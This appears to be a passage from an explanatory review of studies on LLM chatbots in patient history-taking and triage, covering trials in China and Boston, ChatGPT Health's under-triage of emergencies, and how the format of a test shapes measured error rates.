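Trials in clinics suggest that patients can give a chatbot useful information when asked. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients in China, some of whom talked to a history-taking chatbot before seeing a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Chatbot users also found it easier to communicate with the specialist. Patients who used the chatbot on their own did as well as those who had help from staff.

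In a smaller study at a Boston clinic, 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors who watched the conversations never had to stop one on safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group. In both clinics, a doctor was going to see the patient anyway, so a missed symptom was less dangerous than it would be for someone deciding alone at home.

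Cotte and colleagues examined how patients' plans and actual care changed after they used an AI symptom-assessment platform. According to a summary by Xi (2026) on the website 2 Minute Medicine, the patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This supports specialised symptom checkers more than general chatbots.

Recent models still make serious errors about urgency when researchers test them alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for consumers, in January 2026. UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies among its written test cases. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but for diabetic ketoacidosis it advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours.

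Measured triage error rates also depend on the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on the same 60 cases in several formats. With the original structured prompts, 81.8% of their recommendations were acceptable. The models underestimated 16.7% to 50.0% of emergencies, depending on the format. A model can therefore look safe or dangerous depending on how the tester words the case, even without the omissions a real user might make.

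None of these newer studies repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, so they cannot show whether the gap between the models' scores and their users' decisions has narrowed. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a much larger trial that comes closer to doing so. In the completed trial, 6,360 people judged written cases before and after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1. The researchers also tested the models alone and 33 experienced doctors on the same cases. The entry gives no results.
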